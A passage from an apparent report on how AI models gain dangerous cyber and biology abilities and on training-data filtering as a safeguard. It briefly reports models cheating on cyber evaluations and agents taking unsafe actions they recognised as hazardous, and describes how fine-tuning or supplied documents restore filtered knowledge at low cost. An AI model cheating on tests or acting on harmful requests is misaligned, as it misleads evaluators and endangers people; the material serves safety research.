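| Zero Energy | A better-defended network, with no planted route through it | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

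Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be twice as good as the older one at The Last Ones. The newer version's three successes at Cooling Tower are more informative, because the older version had none. The older version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network before it reached the specialised industrial part, which is some evidence that missing knowledge of industrial systems was not the main obstacle, at least in this simulation.

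The designers of the first two simulations planted a route in each, so they could list its steps in advance. Zero Energy, which AISI built with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the two successful models found ways in that nobody had left on purpose. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source of the run counts, and it also reports that one further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

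According to the technical report quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models guessed how an unfamiliar system worked, tested their guesses, built or repaired tools as needed, and "combined what they learned across systems". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. The models combined skills, but they also worked out missing parts on the spot, and a forecast built from a fixed list of steps would leave out any step a model invents. For such a task, it would be better for assessors to list research skills, such as testing a hypothesis about an unfamiliar system, and measure those on harmless problems.

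Forecasting from experience didn't work either. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Success went from no runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to every completed run with GPT-6 Astra, so an assessor who waited for partial success on the whole task would have had no warning.

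These results are for a simplified target. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. No human defenders were watching, some standard protections were off, and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Help Net Security also reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

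Models can also cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a loophole hasn't shown the skills the test was meant to measure, so a tester needs to read the record of a successful attempt before counting it.

A comparison of growth rates favours the combination account without relying on any single simulation. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber exercises, with a fixed budget, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For general software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from figures by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons. If hacking is mostly ordinary software work put to another use, the two abilities should improve at about the same rate, and until early 2026 they did. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above the cyber trend,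 and the cause is disputed.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's abilities came from

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme giving selected companies access to it for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the model's cyber abilities as a combination of other skills, describing them as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" and pointing to its record scores on coding tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives a stronger version of this explanation, in which Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all and the abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

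The two statements are compatible, but only the stronger one rules out direct training as an explanation for the cyber abilities. Strong coding skill could be their main cause even if the model had also practised on security tasks, just as a good programmer can become a good security tester with practice.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic used RL on cyber tasks themselves. The case for it is circumstantial, but each part is reasonable:

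- A computer can check whether an attack worked much more easily than anyone can devise one, so a developer can reward success automatically.
- Open-source software provides an enormous supply of practice material.
- Anthropic already had agent software and closed environments for training on coding tasks. It also had cyber tests from its safety assessments, which it could have turned into training tasks.
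- The model's existing coding skill would have produced the first successes that RL needs.
- The gains were uneven, with the largest in cyber, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. Sharp gains in one area often come from training aimed at it.

The uneven gains are the only item on this list that is evidence about what happened, as opposed to what would have been easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures them most carefully. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. (An early version of Mythos Preview scored much like GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about how good it was.)

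Success on hard, multi-step tasks can rise sharply without special training, however. ExploitGym, another benchmark in Epoch AI's index, asks models to exploit 898 known flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 15 successes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview, a tenfold increase. If each task took ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 66% to 84% would produce that increase. Broad progress in coding could easily account for this. In its technical document on Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reports large gains over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't confined to security.

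Epoch AI's review separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding flaws and exploiting them. The evidence for a leap is strong only for exploiting them. Companies reported more flaws after the launch. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

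The maintainers of the heavily audited software curl had already used several AI tools on it when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A start-up also reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. So the skill of finding flaws was apparently well developed before Mythos Preview, and the newer skill was turning them into complete attacks. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that they were most concerned by the model's ability both to make building blocks from flaws and to combine the blocks. This sequence fits the combination account, in which a model can't do a whole task until the slowest component skill to develop is good enough, but practice aimed at exploitation would produce it too.

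Epoch AI doesn't try to determine how Anthropic trained the model, and benchmark scores alone can't settle it. Either the training record or an experiment could. In the experiment, a developer would train two copies of the same model, one with security tasks and one without, and test both on kinds of flaws neither has practised on.

Even the record might not settle the question, because it is unclear what counts as "security-related". Some bugs are security flaws, so a model trained with RL to find and repair bugs has practised much of the search for flaws, although nobody gave it an attack to carry out. It has also almost certainly read a great deal about security in pretraining. If Anthropic's stronger statement is accurate, the most plausible description is still that the model combined coding skill, general reasoning and ordinary security knowledge, and that its training already included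 closely related tasks.

Direct training probably deserves more weight as an explanation than Anthropic gives it in its statements, because it would be so easy to do and so likely to work. But the company knows what it did, and the public evidence doesn't contradict its account. For someone assessing another model, the dispute matters less than it seems to, because strong general coding skill was essential under either explanation. A model with that skill may already be able to carry out attacks, or may need only a little further training from someone who wants it to.

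Results from other developers also fit both explanations. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones only weeks after Mythos Preview did. By mid-2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. That lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps. The combination account predicts that competitors will catch up quickly, since general coding skill spreads through the whole industry, but they could equally have adopted the same kind of RL.

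### Harmless instructions and harmful requests

Much of the work in cybercrime needs no dangerous skill. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports a talk by Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh on how people in online crime forums used AI between 2022 and the end of 2025. Collier said that most of the coding in cybercrime is the same administration and basic engineering that any small start-up needs. Many users therefore got practical help from ordinary chatbots without having to defeat their safeguards.

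Collier's findings also support the outside-limit account. In most cases, forum members lacked the basic technical skills to use AI effectively for crime itself. But the study ended before Mythos Preview appeared, and the forum members still had to direct the AI's work. A user needs to know much less when an agent can complete a 32-step attack alone.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more direct test. Its "skills" are short written procedures that an agent reads before acting. The procedures covered ordinary work, such as uploading files or publishing content, and contained no harmful aims or unsafe instructions. The study tested whether they would still make agents more likely to act on harmful requests.

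The researchers made 316 pairs of requests, each with a harmless request and a related harmful one, and ran them on five small or mid-sized models. Each agent attempted every request once without help and once with the three most relevant procedures, with everything else kept the same. The table shows the average change in percentage points when agents had the procedures.

| Type of task | Harmless requests completed | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action | Harmful requests completed |
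|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework | +7 | +16 | +12 |
| Tool use, including online services | +11 | +6 | +2 |
| Long computer tasks | +13 | +9 | +4 |
| Average | +10.3 | +10.3 | +6.1 |

All five models took more unsafe actions in all three settings, though the equal averages in the bottom row are a coincidence. The content of the procedures mattered too. Agents took an unsafe action on 53% of harmful requests with relevant procedures and on 43% with randomly chosen ones, about the same as with no procedures. In a closer study of one model, removing the step-by-step instructions but keeping the descriptions lowered the rate by 8 to 19 points.

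Zhang and colleagues had an AI editor revise the procedures over 100 rounds, using feedback only from harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks rose by a further 9.6 points on average, but unsafe actions on harmful requests also rose by 4.9 points.

This is good evidence that harmless know-how carries over to harmful ends, but it doesn't measure ability alone, because agents may take more unsafe actions when they become either more capable or less inclined to refuse. In one example, an agent without help recognised that microwaving a mobile phone was hazardous and declined. With general instructions for operating the appliance, it recognised the risk but did it anyway, though it almost certainly had the ability the first time. The harmful tasks were also fairly simple, and on the tool-use tasks, which are the closest to real misuse, the procedures raised the completion rate by only 2 points.

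Counting only completed harmful tasks understates the harm. Of 151 runs that were safe without procedures, 50 became unsafe with them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent took an unsafe action but never completed the harmful task.

Since the procedures were harmless, inspecting them for dangerous content would have found nothing. The researchers instead added a checker that reviewed each action in light of the request before the agent carried it out. In tests with one model, this cut unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points and kept part of the improvement on harmless tasks. If a dangerous task really is a combination of harmless parts, precautions have to account for how someone uses the parts.

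### Biology and limits outside the model

The combination account fits cyber tasks unusually well, because a model can carry out the whole task in software and find out within seconds whether a step worked. Misusing biology also requires physical materials, equipment and laboratory experience. A model can describe a procedure, but a person has to carry it out, and the feedback is often slow and ambiguous. Specialist knowledge may also matter more in biology than in hacking, which overlaps heavily with everyday programming.

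An outside limit can keep a project's success rate low even when the model improves. Suppose a project has a planning stage, which succeeds 60% of the time with a model's help, and a laboratory stage, which a novice completes successfully 5% of the time. The whole project succeeds 3% of the time. A better model that raises planning success to 95% raises the overall success rate only to about 5%. If the model can also coach the novice to a 20% success rate in the laboratory, the overall rate is 19%. Written tests of biological knowledge mostly measure the first kind of improvement, but the second could matter far more.

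Official assessments haven't resolved which of these cases is closer to reality. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, says that several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the models provide such help. The report also says that leading systems at the time had trouble with physical space and with recovering from basic errors in long workflows. Both weaknesses would matter in a laboratory, though models have improved considerably since.

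Progress on the written parts has been fast. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, found that abilities were improving rapidly in every domain it examined and that models were quickly overtaking expert baselines. Under the outside-limit account, such scores could keep rising for years without much change in what a novice can do, while under the combination account they would be an early warning. Both accounts fit the same scores, so more scores won't show which is right.

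AISI's work on models that handle protein sequences gives some support to the missing-knowledge account. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing selected data before training was an effective and selective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The removed abilities evidently depended on particular data, not just on general skill. But a protein model has no general reasoning to fill the gap, so the result may not carry over to a large language model.

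An assessor can study the laboratory stage safely by giving novices a harmless procedure that needs similar manual skills, and comparing those who have a model's help with those who have only ordinary reference material. If the model's help makes novices more successful in the laboratory, the outside limit is weaker than it looked. If it improves only their written plans, the limit probably holds for similar novices. The comparison is weaker evidence about experienced biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only a piece of knowledge or a plan.

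The evidence is best for cyber tasks and thin for biology, so a well-designed test could overturn the judgements in the last column of the table.

| Account of the task | Evidence for it | Tasks it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of harmless skills | Cyber and general software abilities grew at similar rates until early 2026. Harmless procedures made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. | The everyday work behind cybercrime, and probably much of a multi-step attack on a weakly defended network |
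| Harmless skills plus hazard-specific knowledge | Removing selected data limited what protein models could do. Direct evidence from language models is still needed for each task. | Specialised parts of biology, and other fields that share little with everyday work |
| Limited by something outside the model | Many aspiring cybercriminals lacked the skill to use AI well. Laboratory work needs materials and experience that written tests don't measure. | Tasks with a difficult physical stage, and attacks on networks with alert human defenders |
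| Trained on directly | Mythos Preview's gains were largest in cyber, where a developer can easily reward success. Anthropic reportedly did no such training. | Tasks that a computer can check and that offer plenty of practice material, possibly including the exploitation of software flaws |

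## Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

If a task requires all of its components, a model that lacks one can't do it. To block a dangerous task, a developer should therefore remove the component that matters most to that task and least to harmless work. Hazard-specific knowledge fits that description, so it is the natural target for data filtering.

Suppose a dangerous task has four general steps, at each of which a model succeeds 95% of the time, and one specialised step, at which it succeeds 90% of the time. A harmless task uses the same four general steps. Multiplying the rates gives:

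| Change to the model | Dangerous task | Harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% |
| Specialised step falls from 90% to 2% | 1.6% | 81% |
| Every general step falls from 95% to 85% | 47% | 52% |

Removing the specialised knowledge nearly eliminates the model's ability to do the dangerous task without reducing its performance on the harmless one. Weakening the general skills, which no filter can single out anyway, reduces performance on both tasks, and the model still succeeds at the dangerous one almost half the time.

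The calculation fails if the missing part has a substitute. If the user can paste in a document that lets the model do the specialised step 80% of the time, success at the whole task returns to 65%. With a reliable way to recognise success, 50 independent attempts at the step raise a 2% chance of completing it to 64%, and the whole task then succeeds 52% of the time. Anyone who can download the model can also train the missing knowledge back in. The value of filtering depends on how hard these substitutes are to obtain.

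### A model that never read the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text on biology that someone could misuse. As a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless facts. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target topics. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
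2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which separates the target material from ordinary biology among the documents that remain.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter used only the keyword list and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5% of documents.

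The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Before testing them, O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the multiple-choice questions, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They made one version of the test without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together.

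Filtering lowered the score on the first version, but by less than *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles how an already trained model processes the topic. On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The larger difference was in durability. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking fail, but it did not affect the filtered models. Circuit breaking had apparently only hidden knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

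That is still a modest barrier, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect getting the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

### The same questions with the book open

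O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question on each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory, but that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

So filtering had removed stored facts but not the ability to read a technical passage, find the relevant statement and apply it to a question. The models could learn these general skills from any other subject, and they could still use the removed facts once a prompt supplied them.

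This was an easy test of those skills, because the right passage was already in the prompt. A real user or agent has to find it, and a real task may need facts from several sources. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but know of no direct test of whether the same holds for large models. If so, filtering would also make it harder for a model to find the missing facts. And if a search tool can easily find an answer, the user could probably have found it without the model.

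Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and open-book access together. The open-book result has a benefit for models that stay on the developer's servers, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a library of specialist documents.

### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few sentences of hazardous knowledge. GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this as a reason to filter individual tokens. A developer who removes hazardous passages by discarding whole documents also loses the harmless text around them.

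Rathi and Radford tested removing medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. The stronger version also replaced them with a blank placeholder. They tried settings that filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

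They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much filtering slowed training. The largest model trained on text with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with model size, because filtered models gained less medical ability from each increase in scale than unfiltered ones.

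The exact figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the trend. The trained models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so the figure must come from extending a fitted line. But other tests also showed a severe loss. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, somewhat lower than unfiltered models in biology, and about the same in other subjects. Their written answers to health questions, one of which began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria," were correct at most a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models.

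Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after a leading method for removing knowledge from an already trained model. Filtering also made refusal training more effective. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, those whose training text had placeholders in place of the filtered tokens refused about twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing ordinary requests more often. This is apparently because the filtered models only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

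Filtering might not keep becoming more effective as models get much larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. Filtering would then become less effective beyond some model size.

### Protein models and an $80 repair

The protein study that AISI announced in October 2026 tested durability more directly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made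 up 4.8%.

Filtering worked selectively, and its effect grew with model size. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. For other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

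But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. The table gives the approximate computing cost of recovering the ability to fill in viral sequences, at the study's price of $4 per hour for a leading AI chip.

| Parameters | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

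The amount of training needed rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Even so, the largest model needed less than 0.5% as much text as its original training. These figures leave out the work of finding the data, which is mostly public for proteins. The same researchers estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computation for someone who already had suitable text. In both cases, then, the main protection is that an attacker may lack the data or the expertise to use it.

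Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less. The two studies may disagree less than this suggests, because their baselines differ. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount.

Narrow filters mainly hurt performance on the virus families they removed, and the models didn't readily make up for the loss with what they had learned from other families. But fine-tuning the largest filtered model on harmless data, mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only, raised its correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning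 and stayed well ahead. Part of the filtered model's original deficit was evidently in a general skill at predicting mutations, rather than in knowledge of viruses.

Each result comes from a single training run per model and from one family of models. The tests measure predictions, and nobody has yet established how those relate to the ability to cause harm.

### Broad fields and narrow behaviours

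The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. It cites *Deep Ignorance* for broad fields. For narrower behaviours, it cites a study of toxic language and a study of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left many viruses out of its training data. The Evo 2 study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), found that further training improved the model's predictions about mutations, though they remained only modestly accurate.

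The term "narrower behaviours" covers two separate problems, because predicting mutations requires specialist knowledge, while toxicity depends largely on the kind of text a model tends to produce. In an earlier update in *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) based the distinction on complexity instead, contrasting offensive text with help in developing weapons.

Skill composition can explain part of this pattern. A complex task in a specialised field may need knowledge of that field at many steps. If a task has five steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 59% of the time. A filter that lowers all five steps to 50% cuts this to 3%, while a filter that lowers only one step to 50% cuts it to 33%. A broad filter also removes related material from which a model might have worked out the missing facts.

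Simple harms, by contrast, often consist of parts that are common in training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then tested it on 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of which were intended to elicit an unsafe image.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
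| 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| None that the main classifier flagged | 16.6% |
| None that any of four classifiers flagged | 13.6% |

Some unsafe images must have escaped the classifiers. But the first 1.2% of flagged images added only 4 percentage points to the unsafe output, so a similar number of missed images could hardly account for all of the remaining 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the rest partly to the model's ability to combine what it has learned. For example, a violent picture may need only people, objects and postures that are common in harmless pictures.

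Some models trained without toxic or harmful text were easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered models were. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some familiarity with harmful behaviour to resist it. Skill composition does not explain this effect, because it concerns what a model is able to do.

The breadth of a filter doesn't reliably predict how much ability it removes either. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI reduced the biology-related data in the training of its open model gpt-oss. The researchers expected o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, to do better in biology. However, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. Biology is a broad field, but OpenAI reduced the data without eliminating it, and general reasoning may have made up for some of the loss.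 In the protein study, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, yet at 650 million parameters the narrowest did almost two-thirds as much damage to performance on viral proteins.

Whether the remaining data or the user can replace what the filter removes is a better criterion than breadth. This criterion fits most of the results on ability, but it is easy to find one that fits results already known. In a fair test, developers would predict how well a model could rebuild the removed knowledge for several topics of different breadth, and only then train the filtered models.

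### Choosing what to remove

For each piece of hazard-specific knowledge in the task's dependency graph, a developer should ask whether the task requires it and whether related text in the corpus, a public document, repeated attempts or a fine-tuning dataset could replace it. Knowledge that appears in any textbook is a poor target for removal because a user can supply it. Knowledge of offensive hacking is difficult to remove because it overlaps so closely with defensive work that a filter may remove both.

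Even a well-chosen topic doesn't determine which documents to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers haven't established which training content leads to which ability. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text *about* medicine, when the real target is text that makes a model better at medicine. Some of that text may look unrelated to medicine. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge even from data that a filter has correctly approved, as the combination account would predict.

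Because hazardous documents are rare, even a filter with low error rates can remove mostly harmless text. Suppose that 1 million of a billion documents are hazardous, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also removes 5% of the harmless ones. It discards about 50 million harmless documents, so only 2% of what it removes is hazardous, and 10,000 hazardous documents still get through. A second, more careful stage can recover much of the harmless text, but it risks letting more hazardous text back in. Both kinds of error are more likely with documents in less common languages.

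Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, and a large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filters lowered performance in every area.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace the hazardous facts with false ones by adding documents with incorrect biology to the final phase of training, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised scores on the proxy questions, perhaps because the model learned enough of the field's vocabulary from them to guess better.

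### Checking whether the filter worked

Mistakes in filtering may show up only after a long and expensive training run, so a developer should try the filter on small models first. Small models may understate the filter's effect, which grew with model size in two of the studies, but they can reveal a filter that does nothing. The developer also has to filter the data used in later stages of training, or fine-tuning may put the knowledge back.

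The best comparison is with an otherwise identical model that had no filter. If that costs too much, the developer can predict the specialist score from the model's general ability, as OpenAI did. Several results should raise doubts:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The specialist score is as high as general ability would predict | The filter missed too much, or the model can work out the missing facts |
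| The model does well with answer options and badly without them | The test rewards guessing, so it can't show what the model knows |
| The score jumps after fine-tuning on unrelated text | The knowledge was present all along |
| The score recovers after a little fine-tuning on the hazardous topic | The safeguard lasts only while attackers lack the data |
| The score is low without documents and high with them | A user can supply what is missing |
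| Scores in neighbouring harmless subjects fall sharply | The filter is too wide |

A low score on specialist questions also doesn't prove that the dangerous task has become harder. *Deep Ignorance*, the token-level study and the protein study tested only knowledge or single predictions, not tasks with many dependent steps. An assessor should therefore give the filtered and unfiltered models a safe multi-step task that is supposed to need the missing knowledge, both with and without reference documents. If the filtered model does about as well as the unfiltered one without the documents, either the task didn't need the knowledge or the model found a way around it, and the developer has filtered the wrong thing.

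## Withholding practice and general skills from training

Data filtering has no obvious target when every component of a dangerous task is harmless and useful, as with forging an invoice. To prevent a model from performing such a task, a developer would have to withhold something other than specialised knowledge. The table compares three possibilities.

| Left out of training | What this should prevent | What it costs |
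|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of the dangerous task (forged invoices) | Imitation of a known method | Little, except to people who need to recognise the task, such as fraud investigators |
| Practice at combining skills in that field (multi-step bookkeeping) | Reliable work on long tasks in the field | Worse performance on legitimate long tasks in the field |
| Some general skills (arithmetic or page layout) | Every task that needs those skills | All harmless work that needs them, and any skill that builds on them |

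### Worked examples of the task

Leaving examples of a task out of the training data rules out direct training on it, but the model may still combine the skills it requires by itself. The Skill-Mix results suggest that GPT-4 could already do this with randomly chosen skills in 2023. Honest invoices also look almost the same as forged ones, so a model can learn from them how to write a forgery, and a filter that looks for forgeries will leave them in.

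Withholding practice should matter more when a dangerous task is unlike any harmless task. Two of the models in Qu's experiment learned nothing from RL until they were given examples of some combinations. But 100 examples were enough, and a user who can fine-tune a model could supply them.

### Facts that a model infers from hints

Removing a fact from the training data doesn't remove the other documents that imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work out a fact that no single document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from five places with meaningless names to known cities. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the place it was paired with, and they added some error to the distances.

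The fine-tuned model could identify City 50337 as Paris and correctly answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. It gave these answers more often when asked about City 50337 than when asked about the other places, so it wasn't just guessing famous cities.

In another task, the model saw only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6. It could often write the definition (divide by three and round down) and work backwards from an output to an input, but it never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complex patterns.

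These results are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge than they may seem. The model already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place, and it already knew how to divide by three. When a developer has removed a fact, the model may have nothing familiar to connect the hints to.

Later evidence is mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after learning how several fictitious chatbots behave, could infer which of them had produced sample answers in its training data, though not for every behaviour. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models had trouble deriving new knowledge from facts learned in training, but could easily do so when the facts were in the prompt.

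By contrast, Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning, though they didn't let it reason in writing. Training may be better than prompting for averaging many noisy measurements but worse for linking a few clear statements.

Inferring a fact is different from combining skills. Inference supplies a missing component, whereas combination uses components the model already has. A tester can usually separate them by asking for the fact on its own:

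- If the model knows a fact that the developer removed, it either inferred the fact or learned it from text that the filter missed.
- If the model doesn't know the fact, but completes the task when the prompt supplies it, only that component was missing.
- If the model knows every fact, has every skill and still fails, the difficulty is in combining them.

A model's ability to infer missing facts can undermine mainly the filtering of knowledge, while its ability to combine skills can undermine attempts to withhold examples or practice. Inference during training is also hard to monitor because the model doesn't have to write down the steps.

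### Practice at combining in one field

A developer could leave a field's component skills in the training data but avoid training the model on tasks that combine them. The main reason to doubt this approach is that the model can practise combining skills in other fields. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice at combining string functions roughly doubled a model's accuracy on Countdown if the model already knew Countdown's basic skills. If such transfer is common, practice in mathematics and ordinary programming could prepare a model for dangerous tasks in a field where it had no practice.

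Developers have good reason to want this transfer. Yuan and colleagues tested for it because collecting combined tasks for every new field is impractical. They think it may also explain other researchers' findings that RL on logic puzzles made models better at mathematics, and that fields with more coverage in pretraining gained more from practice in other fields. If they are right, withholding a field's component skills limits a model's ability in that field more than withholding practice does, but developers want to keep the components that are harmless.

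The experiment can't support a forecast about dangerous real-world tasks. It used one small model and one pair of puzzles with short, exact steps, and the model still failed most of the Countdown problems. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have less clearly separated skills and more varied structures. The result shows that a developer can't assume withholding practice in one field will work, but it doesn't show how much a model's cyber ability, for example, would improve from practice at ordinary programming.

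### Anthropic's models without cyber training

Anthropic's attempts to hold back cyber ability in several commercial models provide more realistic evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, according to ITPro. Reviewing the published tests in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but had similar cyber ability. This is consistent with a successful attempt, but outsiders can't tell how much the attempt contributed without an otherwise identical model trained normally.

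Anthropic avoided training its next two Opus models on cyber tasks. Opus 4.8, released in May, still did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when its safeguards were off, though Anthropic found it substantially behind Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 5, released in July, improved greatly at cyber tasks because it had become more capable in general, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

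Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the tests before its release, compares it with Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos 5:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
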